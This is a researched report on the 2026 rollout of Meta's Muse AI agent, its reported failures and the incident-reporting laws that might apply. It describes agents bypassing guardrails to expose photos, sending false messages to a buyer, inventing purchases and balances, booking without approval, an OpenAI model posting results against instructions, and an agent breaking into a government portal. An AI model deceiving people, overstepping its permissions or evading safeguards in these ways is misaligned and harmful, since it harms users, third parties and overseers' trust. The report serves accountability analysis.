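The separate machines should keep one user's data out of another user's conversations. Sentinel and the approval prompts should stop actions the user hasn't permitted, and the audit trail should help the user find mistakes afterwards. But none of these safeguards appears to check whether Muse's statements are true. Sentinel also can't detect when a user has granted a permission without understanding how much it covers.

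### What employees reported in launch week

The same launch-day report described posts Meta employees had written that week. One employee found Muse so good at arranging itineraries and transport that they called it "the third participant" on their three-week honeymoon in Indonesia.

Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors and sometimes switched the monitoring off for no apparent reason. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote that he had to keep logging back in, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

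Other posts described leaks. In one case, someone asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos. Reuters didn't say who could see the exposed photos. Meta did not immediately respond to questions about these incidents.

The posts show that Meta released Muse while employees were still reporting serious faults, but not how common the faults were or whether the public version had them too.

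### From 730,000 downloads to 10 million

Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 730,000 downloads in its first five days (Financial Express, 2026). By comparison, Anthropic admitted 1,000 people to the first stage of its Chrome pilot. Muse's downloads passed 2.5 million after 13 days, as Columbus reported in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (2026). They were above 10 million by mid-November, after launches in Japan and Singapore.

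Meta promoted Muse to the more than 3.6 billion people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta says about a quarter of account holders return each day. With 10 million accounts, that is roughly 2.5 million people a day. A fault that affects one daily user in a million would reach two or three people every day.

### Amazon's block and Walmart's alternative

On September 20, 12 days after the launch, Amazon blocked Muse from its shop, as Bishop reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Anyone who sends Muse there now sees a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off the site, but Meta refused, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*.

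Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* lists Amazon's complaints. Meta hadn't asked for permission, Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. It could also open account pages and order histories when a user told it to.

Meta denies compromising anyone's credentials. It said in its launch announcement that login details go into encrypted storage on the virtual machine, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* set this claim against Amazon's accusations. The claim addresses the fear that the model might reveal a password, but it also confirms that Meta's system stores the credentials, which was part of Amazon's complaint. It doesn't address whether Muse should identify itself.

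Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep Muse out. It runs its own shopping agents and bars other outside agents too, so the block isn't evidence that Muse was unusually dangerous. Amazon says its own agent identifies itself on other companies' sites and lets brands opt out. It had earlier taken action against Perplexity's Comet, but a court ruling weakened its argument under federal anti-hacking law. It could still sue over its terms of service. Amazon said it was talking to Meta and wouldn't comment on legal action.

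Koh attributes the similar blocks by JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and Amtrak to both security concerns and conflicting commercial interests. Walmart instead plans to let customers create agent profiles in their accounts, so that an agent's purchases stay separate from their own. This would also help Walmart measure failures, because it could compare the return rate for agents' purchases with the rate for items customers chose themselves.

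### A flaw in the Mac app

On September 21, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malicious software already running on a Mac could take over the user's Muse session without special permission from the operating system. In a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it. According to Financial Express, the flaw also exposed the user's dictated speech and its transcript.

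Columbus reports that Meta fixed the app within a day. Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in una backdoor* reports that David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division behind Muse, stressed that an attacker would already need malicious code on the Mac. This requirement greatly reduces the number of people at risk. But if a Mac did have such code, the flaw could turn a limited intrusion into access to everything the user had let Muse use. Wardle showed that the attack worked but did not show that criminals had used it.

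An outsider published a serious flaw in Meta's Mac app within three days of its September 18 release. Columbus found that after the repair, corporate security teams still had no central way to see what Muse could reach on their employees' computers.

### The keyboard sale

Eighteen days after the American launch, on September 26, a man named Usman went with his wife and daughter to a Toronto apartment building to buy a keyboard. He had agreed on a price with the seller, Matt Robb, on Facebook Marketplace and received the address. When he wrote that he had arrived, he got the reply "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out. He left after 20 minutes and an hour later received an apology saying that Robb had got "tied up".

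Robb, who reviews consumer technology, hadn't written any of these messages. Muse had negotiated the sale, sent the address, falsely said he was there and made up his excuse, according to the Guardian's account as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026). Robb said he had told Muse where pickups would take place but hadn't agreed to let it give buyers the address.

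Singleton replied publicly that Meta was investigating. He added that Meta had consistently found in similar reports that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly, as Sood reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026). Mint pointed out that Robb's screenshots couldn't show why Muse treated the pickup as approved, and that only a log or an explanation from Meta could.

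Robb then went through the records with Meta's team and added that, during setup, Muse had asked him for one-time or permanent permission to message buyers, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The message template included the address he had entered. He had still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted an offer. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that Meta found no breach of his privacy settings and, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) also attributes the pickup to a standing message setting.

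Muse therefore probably had technical permission to send the address, though neither Meta nor Robb appears to have published the full records. The permission covered more than Robb realised. People make deals on Marketplace by exchanging messages, so an agent that can send any message can also make a deal. Sentinel could have checked every message against Robb's settings and found nothing wrong.

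Telling Usman that Robb was there was a different failure, because it was false regardless of what Muse had permission to do. Muse later suggested changing its automatic replies so they wouldn't say Robb was present without checking. Robb proposed labelling such messages "Sent By Muse", which would at least have told Usman that software was answering him. Usman left a negative review but later came back and bought something else.

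### Bank balances nobody had shared

On November 18, Reuters published a review of more than two dozen internal posts about Muse, many from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds it. BNN Bloomberg (*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, 2026) and The Straits Times (*Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*) carried the story.

One employee got regular messages from Muse about weather and tides for fishing. In November, Muse also included the balances of two bank accounts, at Capital One and Charles Schwab. The employee had never given Muse a bank account or discussed banking with it, and feared it was sending him someone else's information. Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed.

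Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, information the model had made up, and that Meta had already addressed them. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026) describes a fuller explanation that a member of the Muse team had given employees in early November. Muse has instructions that push it to write to users between sessions, and these seemed to make it invent messages. The invented messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security, and some included bitcoin balances.

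This explanation is plausible because an agent that has to send an update when nothing has happened may well make one up. A balance given to the cent isn't evidence of a real account, since a language model can easily produce a precise number. But many of the stray messages read like answers to somebody else's questions, which a leak would also produce. In one case, Muse offered to write to a seller about a coffee table. When the employee questioned this, Muse replied that it had included details of a delivery that didn't seem to be the employee's. That reply isn't good evidence of a leak either, because the model could have invented it along with the original message.

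A leak is possible even with separate virtual machines, because Muse sends some data out of the machine to run the model, and a mix-up could in principle happen at that step. Meta could test the two explanations by checking whether the balances, or the conversation about the coffee table, match anything in another user's records. It hasn't published the results of such a check.

A user had reported a similar problem in late September. A member of the Muse team said on social media at the time that it was a temporary glitch related to hallucinations and had been resolved the same day. The bank message came at least a month later, so either the repair was incomplete or a different fault produced similar messages. Meta launched Muse in Japan and Singapore between the two reports.

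### Purchases nobody approved

Employees also said that Muse described purchases that never happened and made up the prices of things they did buy, which cost them money. One said it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had mistakenly signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month, up from $200, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*, which summarises an Ars Technica article.

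Meta says Muse cannot make a purchase without the user's approval. If that is correct, the employee who reported the Airbnb booking must have approved it, perhaps through a standing permission like Robb's or a prompt that didn't make the terms clear. Alternatively, the safeguard may have failed, or an internal test version may have lacked it. The audit trail should show whether a prompt appeared and what it said, but neither the employee nor Meta has made it public.

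Roberts called the examples in the Reuters report "isolated incidents". He said that Meta prioritises safety, tests extensively internally and keeps updating its products to improve protections. Meta told Ars Technica that internal testing exists to find such problems, and that employees' versions of Muse have features and behaviour unavailable to the public.

Some of the faults may therefore never have reached customers. But Meta didn't say which ones in its reply, and the September report of a stray message came from a user. Customers who run into such a fault may have to bear the consequences, because Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

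### Reading messages from Signal

Another employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She was sure she hadn't given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

Reuters then tried to reproduce what she had seen, with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. The Straits Times reports that Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop when testers asked it to. Permissions granted during setup gave it access to notifications on the phone and to accessibility and screenshot tools on the laptop. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

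The test confirmed that the problem wasn't limited to one employee's phone. She had been alarmed that Muse read such messages without being asked, and the test didn't measure how often it does that. Muse read the messages after they had arrived, so the test didn't show that it had broken Signal's encryption, which protects messages while they travel between devices.

Roberts said that Muse needs to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and that it can reach other apps only through permissions they explicitly grant. The employee's account and Meta's may both be accurate if she approved access to notifications without realising that it included her sister's messages. The screens she saw during setup would help settle this. Either way, Muse's connector settings didn't give users the complete control they appeared to offer, because a user could decline to connect an app and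 still let Muse read its messages through the phone.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said Meta had shown no respect for "basic privacy or cybersecurity" when it released Muse. She wants developers to be able to mark their apps as off-limits to agents, AI companies to respect the mark, and operating systems to enforce it.

Apple had already heard a related complaint in September, when Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, said that Muse had copied 187,000 lines of messages from his Mac even though he had switched off its full disk access. In October, Apple promised tighter controls because some developers were using full disk access in risky ways. Such use doesn't obviously explain Aten's case, since he said the setting was off.

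Apple's update, released the week of the Reuters report, went further by sharply restricting developers' use of accessibility tools on Macs and introducing a separate set of permissions for agents. These changes effectively closed the route Reuters had found. Google said it was considering changes to give people more control, but noted that Android users "must deliberately grant permissions" before an app can read notifications.

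### Britain, six days later

Meta launched Muse in the UK on November 24, and in its announcement repeated the promise that Muse asks before important actions and shows everything it has done. Meta also said that it had "set a high bar" for Muse's unprompted messages, and that users could reduce them or turn them off. The announcement didn't mention invented bank balances, though these controls may help users who are worried about them.

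The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* says, without naming a source, that most of the problems Reuters reported are understood to come from a bug that Meta has since fixed. A single bug could explain many of the stray messages, but it probably doesn't explain the Signal access, which relied on permissions that Meta defended.

Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the CMA, said the regulator now needed to examine "how Muse actually works in practice", according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. The ICO said it had told Meta before the launch that both users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public presumably includes people like Usman and the employee's sister, who never installed the app.

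### Who found each failure, and when

The table shows days since the US launch on September 8. "Yes" in the last column means Meta launched Muse in another country before anyone announced a fix. Meta may have fixed some of these faults without saying so.

| Failure | Who found it | Days after launch | Response | New countries before a known fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring that stopped silently, exposed iCloud photos | Staff | 0 | No immediate reply from Meta | Yes |
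| Unidentified visits to Amazon, stored logins | Affected company | 12 | Amazon blocked Muse; Meta said Muse can't see passwords | Yes |
| Mac app open to hijacking | Outside researcher | 13 | Meta fixed it within a day | No |
| Messages copied from a Mac | Journalist | 22 or fewer | Apple changed Mac permissions in November | Yes |
| Address and false replies sent to a buyer | User | 18 | Meta found no breach and promised a clearer explanation | Yes |
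| Messages that seemed meant for others | User, then staff | 22 or fewer, then 54 or more | Meta blamed hallucinations and said it had addressed them | Yes |
| Restaurant booking in Singapore that Muse couldn't cancel | Journalist | 50 | None found | Yes |
| Airbnb stay, invented purchases | Staff | Made public on day 71 | Meta called the reported cases isolated | Yes |
| Signal messages read through device permissions | Staff, then Reuters with Signal and AI Now | Made public on day 71 | Meta said users grant access; Apple closed the Mac route; Google is considering changes | Yes, on Android |

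Only the Mac app flaw has a clear public record of being fixed before the next launch. It was also the easiest to fix, because Wardle could show exactly what was wrong and Meta could remove the faulty setting. Permissions that users misunderstand and false messages that appear only occasionally are harder to fix.

### Which failures needed the public

Employees had found the unreliable monitoring and the exposed photos before Muse launched, so Meta didn't need the public to discover either. Employees also reported the bank balances, the Airbnb booking and the access to Signal. Those posts came after the launch, but an employee with the same version, a phone and a bank card could have run into the same faults in August.

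Other failures were harder to find inside the company. A small internal test might not have provoked Amazon's objection to a competitor's product visiting its shop. Robb's buyer was a stranger who thought he was talking to a person, whereas a colleague playing the buyer would have known about the agent. But an employee selling a real keyboard could have discovered the same problem. Wardle needed a copy of the Mac app, but Meta could have given him one before releasing it.

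Finding the failed cancellation required testing in Singapore because the booking site was local. Muse also recommended a recently closed restaurant when Koh tried it there, but it could make that mistake in any country with outdated online listings.

Little of what the launch revealed depended on its starting in the United States. The keyboard sale took place in Canada, and access to Signal depended on the device. Reuters saw employees' posts but not the complaints customers sent privately to Meta, so the public may have found many more failures than the table suggests.

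### Why two dozen posts don't give a failure rate

Outsiders can't calculate how often Muse fails, because Meta hasn't published the number of errands or failures. Even estimates of the failure rate among employees could vary enormously, depending on assumptions that nobody outside the company can check.

Suppose 10,000 employees each gave Muse one errand a day for 70 days, or 700,000 errands, and 24 posts each described one failure. Muse would have failed about once in 29,000 errands if employees posted about every failure, or about once in 600 if they posted about only 2% of them. There were probably more posts, since Reuters saw only some of them, and several posts may stem from the same fault.

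A rate for employees wouldn't apply to the public, who use different versions of Muse and may give it different errands. For the same reason, we can't tell from the posts whether Muse became safer between September and November. Meta would have to compare the same kinds of errand across versions, and do this in each country to find out whether Muse fails more often in Japan than in the United States.

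## Who must be told when an agent fails, and does it depend on the country?

The public learned of Muse's failures from users, researchers and leaked posts. Meta may have told regulators about some of them in confidence, but in most cases it probably didn't have to. The new laws on AI incidents cover catastrophes and systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. An ordinary mistake by a consumer agent is more likely to be reported to a regulator under older data breach laws, which vary by country.

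The table shows the main duties as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (the UK's version is nearly the same) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the company becomes aware, where feasible | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | In force |
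| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority where it happened, or the EU's AI Office | Probably no practical effect before December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | In force since August 2025 |
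| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same as California's | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | From January 1, 2027 |
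| Japan's privacy law | A leak, or likely leak, of sensitive data, data that could cause financial loss, data possibly taken for an improper purpose, or data on more than 1,000 people | First report in about 3 to 5 days, full report in 30 (60 if the purpose may be improper) | Personal Information Protection Commission, and the people affected | In force since April 2022 |
| Singapore's privacy law | A breach likely to cause significant harm, or affecting at least 500 people | 3 days after the company decides that it must report | Personal Data Protection Commission, and usually the people affected if significant harm is likely | In force since 2021 |

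Japan and Singapore have no equivalent duty specific to AI incidents. Japan's AI law of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with the government but sets no reporting deadline, and Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary.

### The European duties

Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. Article 33 of the GDPR, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, and a company that misses it must explain the delay. European regulators consider a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened, so it has a short time to investigate a suspicion. It must also record breaches it doesn't report.

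The EU may soon relax this duty. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that companies report only high-risk breaches and have 96 hours to do so. The EU split off the AI Act changes and passed them first, while negotiations over the GDPR continued, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 73 of the AI Act is meant to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The article covers only high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the obligations for systems on the act's list of sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Obligations for AI built into regulated products now start in August 2028.

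It is less clear when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it may still start in August 2026. But section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and without them Article 73 has little to apply to.

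Booking restaurants isn't on the list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. But a small business that used a general agent to rank job applicants might take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider. The amended act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original developer to tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

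According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the developer of a high-risk system must tell the authorities about an incident before investigating it by altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule affects rollbacks, so a developer that wants to repair an agent immediately should at least keep the faulty version and the logs.

The two-day deadline for a widespread infringement is also unlikely to apply to a developer that launches in only one EU country. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, such an infringement generally has to affect people in several EU countries, though an agent launched in one could still email people in the others.

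Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, so it can apply to a consumer agent's underlying model even if the agent itself isn't high-risk. The Commission's reporting template, published in November 2025, follows the incident reporting commitment in the voluntary code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but Article 55 still applies to any Meta model in this category on the EU market.

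### How large a loss would have to be in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

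The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. California uses the same thresholds.

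Suppose a faulty update makes an agent buy non-refundable bookings at $500 each. The loss would exceed $1 billion only after more than two million bookings, or about one for every five of the 10 million Muse accounts that existed in October. Even then, the developer could argue that a mistaken purchase isn't theft because nobody intended to steal.

A much smaller failure could fall under these laws if it injured someone. In testing, Operator once set a medication reminder for the wrong date. If such a mistake put someone in hospital, the developer would have to decide whether it had lost control of the model or the model had made an error, and New York's list of definitions doesn't include "loss of control".

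The two states differ mainly on timing. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred, or have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

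### Three failures under these rules

The table below shows what each law would require if failures like those in the Muse launch happened where that law applies. Each example affects one person unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | Address sent to a stranger | Non-refundable booking without approval | Suspected leak between accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Possibly | Probably not | Yes, if the leak is real and puts someone at risk |
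| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the agent isn't high-risk | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unclear if many people are affected |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Japan | Probably not | No | Yes, if a leak is likely and includes payment credentials or data on more than 1,000 people |
| Singapore | Probably not | No | Yes, if it is real and includes names with certain financial details, or affects 500 people |

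If an agent sends a seller's address to a buyer in France, Meta's duty to report it under the GDPR depends first on whether it counts as a breach of security. If the seller had given the agent permanent permission to send messages, as Robb did in the keyboard sale, Meta could argue that its security worked as designed and that the fault lay in a badly explained setting. A regulator might answer that the seller never authorised that particular disclosure. If it was a breach and the risk wasn't negligible, Meta would have to notify the Irish data protection authority, which is its lead authority. It would have to warn the seller only if the risk was high, as it might be for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

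Japan and Singapore set clearer thresholds for this case. Japan's rules don't usually treat an ordinary home address as sensitive, and one person is far below the threshold of 1,000 people. Singapore lists the kinds of data whose disclosure it treats as significant harm, and an address alone isn't on the list.

The unwanted booking is mainly a matter for the user, the seller and the bank. The agent gives the user's name to a hotel, which might technically be an unauthorised disclosure, but the risk is usually small. In the EU, customers can generally demand a refund from their bank for a payment they didn't authorise, but the bank may argue that the customer authorised it by giving the agent their payment details. None of the laws in the table requires the developer to tell a consumer regulator how many such disputes it has.

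Whether a developer must report a suspected leak depends first on whether the data is real. An agent that invents a bank balance hasn't exposed anyone's account. If the balance belongs to another user, the developer has a data breach, though it might not need to report it if nobody could tell whose balance it was. Under the GDPR, the developer can't avoid the reporting deadline by declining to investigate, because regulators expect it to find out promptly whether a breach occurred.

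Japan also requires companies to report likely leaks, so a company may have to report before it is certain. Singapore gives companies time to assess a suspected breach, normally up to 30 days according to the regulator's guidance, before the three-day deadline starts. A company that takes 30 days to assess a leak and three more to report it could comply in Singapore but miss Germany's deadline by weeks.

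In the United States, where Muse started, every state has its own breach law. Most focus on names combined with details such as Social Security numbers or bank credentials, so an address or a balance alone usually wouldn't qualify. Meta may therefore have had no duty to report any of these failures in the US. In Canada, where the keyboard sale took place, companies have to report security breaches that create a real risk of significant harm, but it is again an open question whether the failure was a security breach.

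### Whether the next country would find out

Regulators in later launch countries mostly have no right to automatic notice of earlier failures. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a developer reports an incident to the authorities of the EU country where it occurred, so it is unclear which EU authority, if any, would be told about an incident confined to Ohio. Within the EU, national authorities must immediately pass serious incidents to the Commission. If a high-risk agent had a serious incident in Ireland, the Commission should know before the agent launched in Germany.

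The American state laws keep reports largely confidential. California exempts them from public records requests. Its statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the state share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which could include foreign regulators, but it isn't required to share reports with them.

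California must also publish anonymised totals each year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027, as the first due date, and New York's first report is due a year later. These reports may show how common catastrophic incidents are, but a British official won't be able to use them to check how Muse performed in Texas.

A regulator can instead ask the developer. The ICO had a chance to ask about the American launch when it spoke to Meta before Muse reached Britain. For regulators without such contact, press reports like the Reuters investigation may be the best source.

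### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long it can take for a government to learn of a failure by another country's agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking up medical spending for an internal OpenAI test, so this was not a consumer launch. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards on public models.

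The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the intrusion happened on June 18. According to the documents, it happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, which was still June 18 in California. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10.

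OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI had emailed the notification to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and staff didn't see it until the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19.

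By then, 92 days had passed since the intrusion, by Australian dates. Up to 54 of them passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, at least 29 more before it sent the email, and the last nine inside the Australian government. A 72-hour deadline starting on August 12 would have meant a warning by August 15, 26 days sooner but still eight weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI could have shortened the longest delay only by detecting the break-in earlier.

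Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Because there was no known injury, the incident probably wouldn't count under SB 53 unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Privacy laws might not apply either if no personal data was involved. A foreign government whose system is broken into may therefore have no right to be told under the laws that seem most relevant.

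Australia plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. They include mandatory reporting by a deadline the government hasn't settled, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies that report on time may get some protection from penalties, which could make them less afraid to admit a failure.

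### Voluntary reports

Anyone can submit a failure to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that gathers cases from news coverage. The OECD is also developing a common reporting format, and the EU hopes to align its own system with this work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents*.

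These databases can help a regulator find out whether an agent has failed in a similar way elsewhere, but they can't give a failure rate. A strange case involving a famous company may get dozens of articles, while a hundred people who pay for the wrong hotel room without complaining publicly may get none. A database usually repeats what journalists could establish, so an entry about Muse's bank balances wouldn't settle whether the balances came from another account.

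Bug bounty reports go to the developer, and researchers often keep a flaw secret until the developer fixes it. This secrecy protects users from attackers but leaves regulators uninformed.

Developers' reports can contain details that no outsider has. In September, a government employee in Australia noted press reports that OpenAI would disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready to disclose, or within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Such a promise still lets the company decide what counts as an incident and when it is ready to disclose. Companies also decide what to include in system cards, which usually appear when a model launches, before the public can find its faults.

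California and New York also accept reports from the public, so an employee or user can report a failure to the state without waiting for the developer. But these channels are for critical safety incidents and probably don't cover errors such as an agent booking the wrong flight.

### What robotaxi companies have to report

Robotaxis also reach the public in stages, usually city by city. But since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under its Standing General Order, whichever city they happen in. NHTSA publishes much of the data, so officials in the next city can look up earlier crashes.

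The reporting threshold is far lower than in the AI incident laws. NHTSA's 2025 version of the order requires companies to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send them to hospital, within five days. They must report other crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. An agent's unauthorised holiday booking could easily cost that much, but its developer has no equivalent report to file.

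A reporting duty also depends on companies reporting honestly. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging.

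California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and said the company had not initially shown it the full video. Cruise disputed this. It hired a law firm, which later found that employees had tried to show officials the whole video but had connection problems, and that they hadn't pointed out the dragging. Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city, so a failure in San Francisco also halted them in Texas and Arizona.

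In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and, in a separate criminal case, $500,000 for submitting a false one. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December. The 2025 changes loosened the federal rules in some respects. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and there was no $1,000 threshold.

Crashes are also easier to report than agents' mistakes. A car usually records the collision on its cameras, and the other driver or the police can report it independently. If an agent falsely tells a stranger that someone is waiting at the door, the developer's log may be the only evidence that software wrote the message. A reporting rule for agents would first have to specify which mistakes count. Payments without valid approval would be among the easier ones to define, because the developer can compare the bank's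 record with the approval prompt.

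## Is gradual release the right way to introduce agents?

Reporting rules apply only after an agent has failed. Until then, the developer decides how many people use it and what it may do for them. OpenAI is the best-known advocate of making that decision in steps, an approach that *How we think about safety and alignment* calls iterative deployment. The company releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer.

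OpenAI once expected AI to leap from solving toy problems to transforming the world. To prepare, it treated early systems, including GPT-2, more cautiously than their abilities seemed to warrant. It now expects steadier progress, so it considers experience with the current system a good guide to the next.

This argument supports releasing agents early, but it doesn't show that the first release should be small, because a developer could also learn from each system by releasing it worldwide at once.

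### Why start small?

The simplest reason is that a faulty update, such as one that deletes calendar events, reaches fewer people.

Real use also produces evidence that laboratory tests don't. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020, and its *Language model safety and misuse* reports that misuse often differed from what the company had feared most.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent example that is closer to a staged rollout. During limited, monitored use inside the company, a model that can work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed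 a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company then restored limited access.

OpenAI's account gives no failure rates, and the users were its own staff, so the account doesn't show that the public had to be involved. Restricting use to staff also didn't keep every consequence inside the company. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on an internal chat service, but the model also submitted them to a public coding project. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

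A slow release can also give other people time to adapt. OpenAI made this argument for GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the nine months between releasing the smallest and largest versions let OpenAI study the smaller models first. They also hoped that researchers would find ways to reduce misuse and that the public would become more sceptical of what it read.

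Banks, shops and makers of operating systems need similar time to prepare for agents. About ten weeks after Muse's American launch, Apple restricted the tools that agents could use on Macs, and Walmart is planning separate customer profiles for agents. But users benefit from these changes only if the developer waits for them. Meta had already released Muse in Canada, Japan, Singapore and Mexico when Apple's update arrived.

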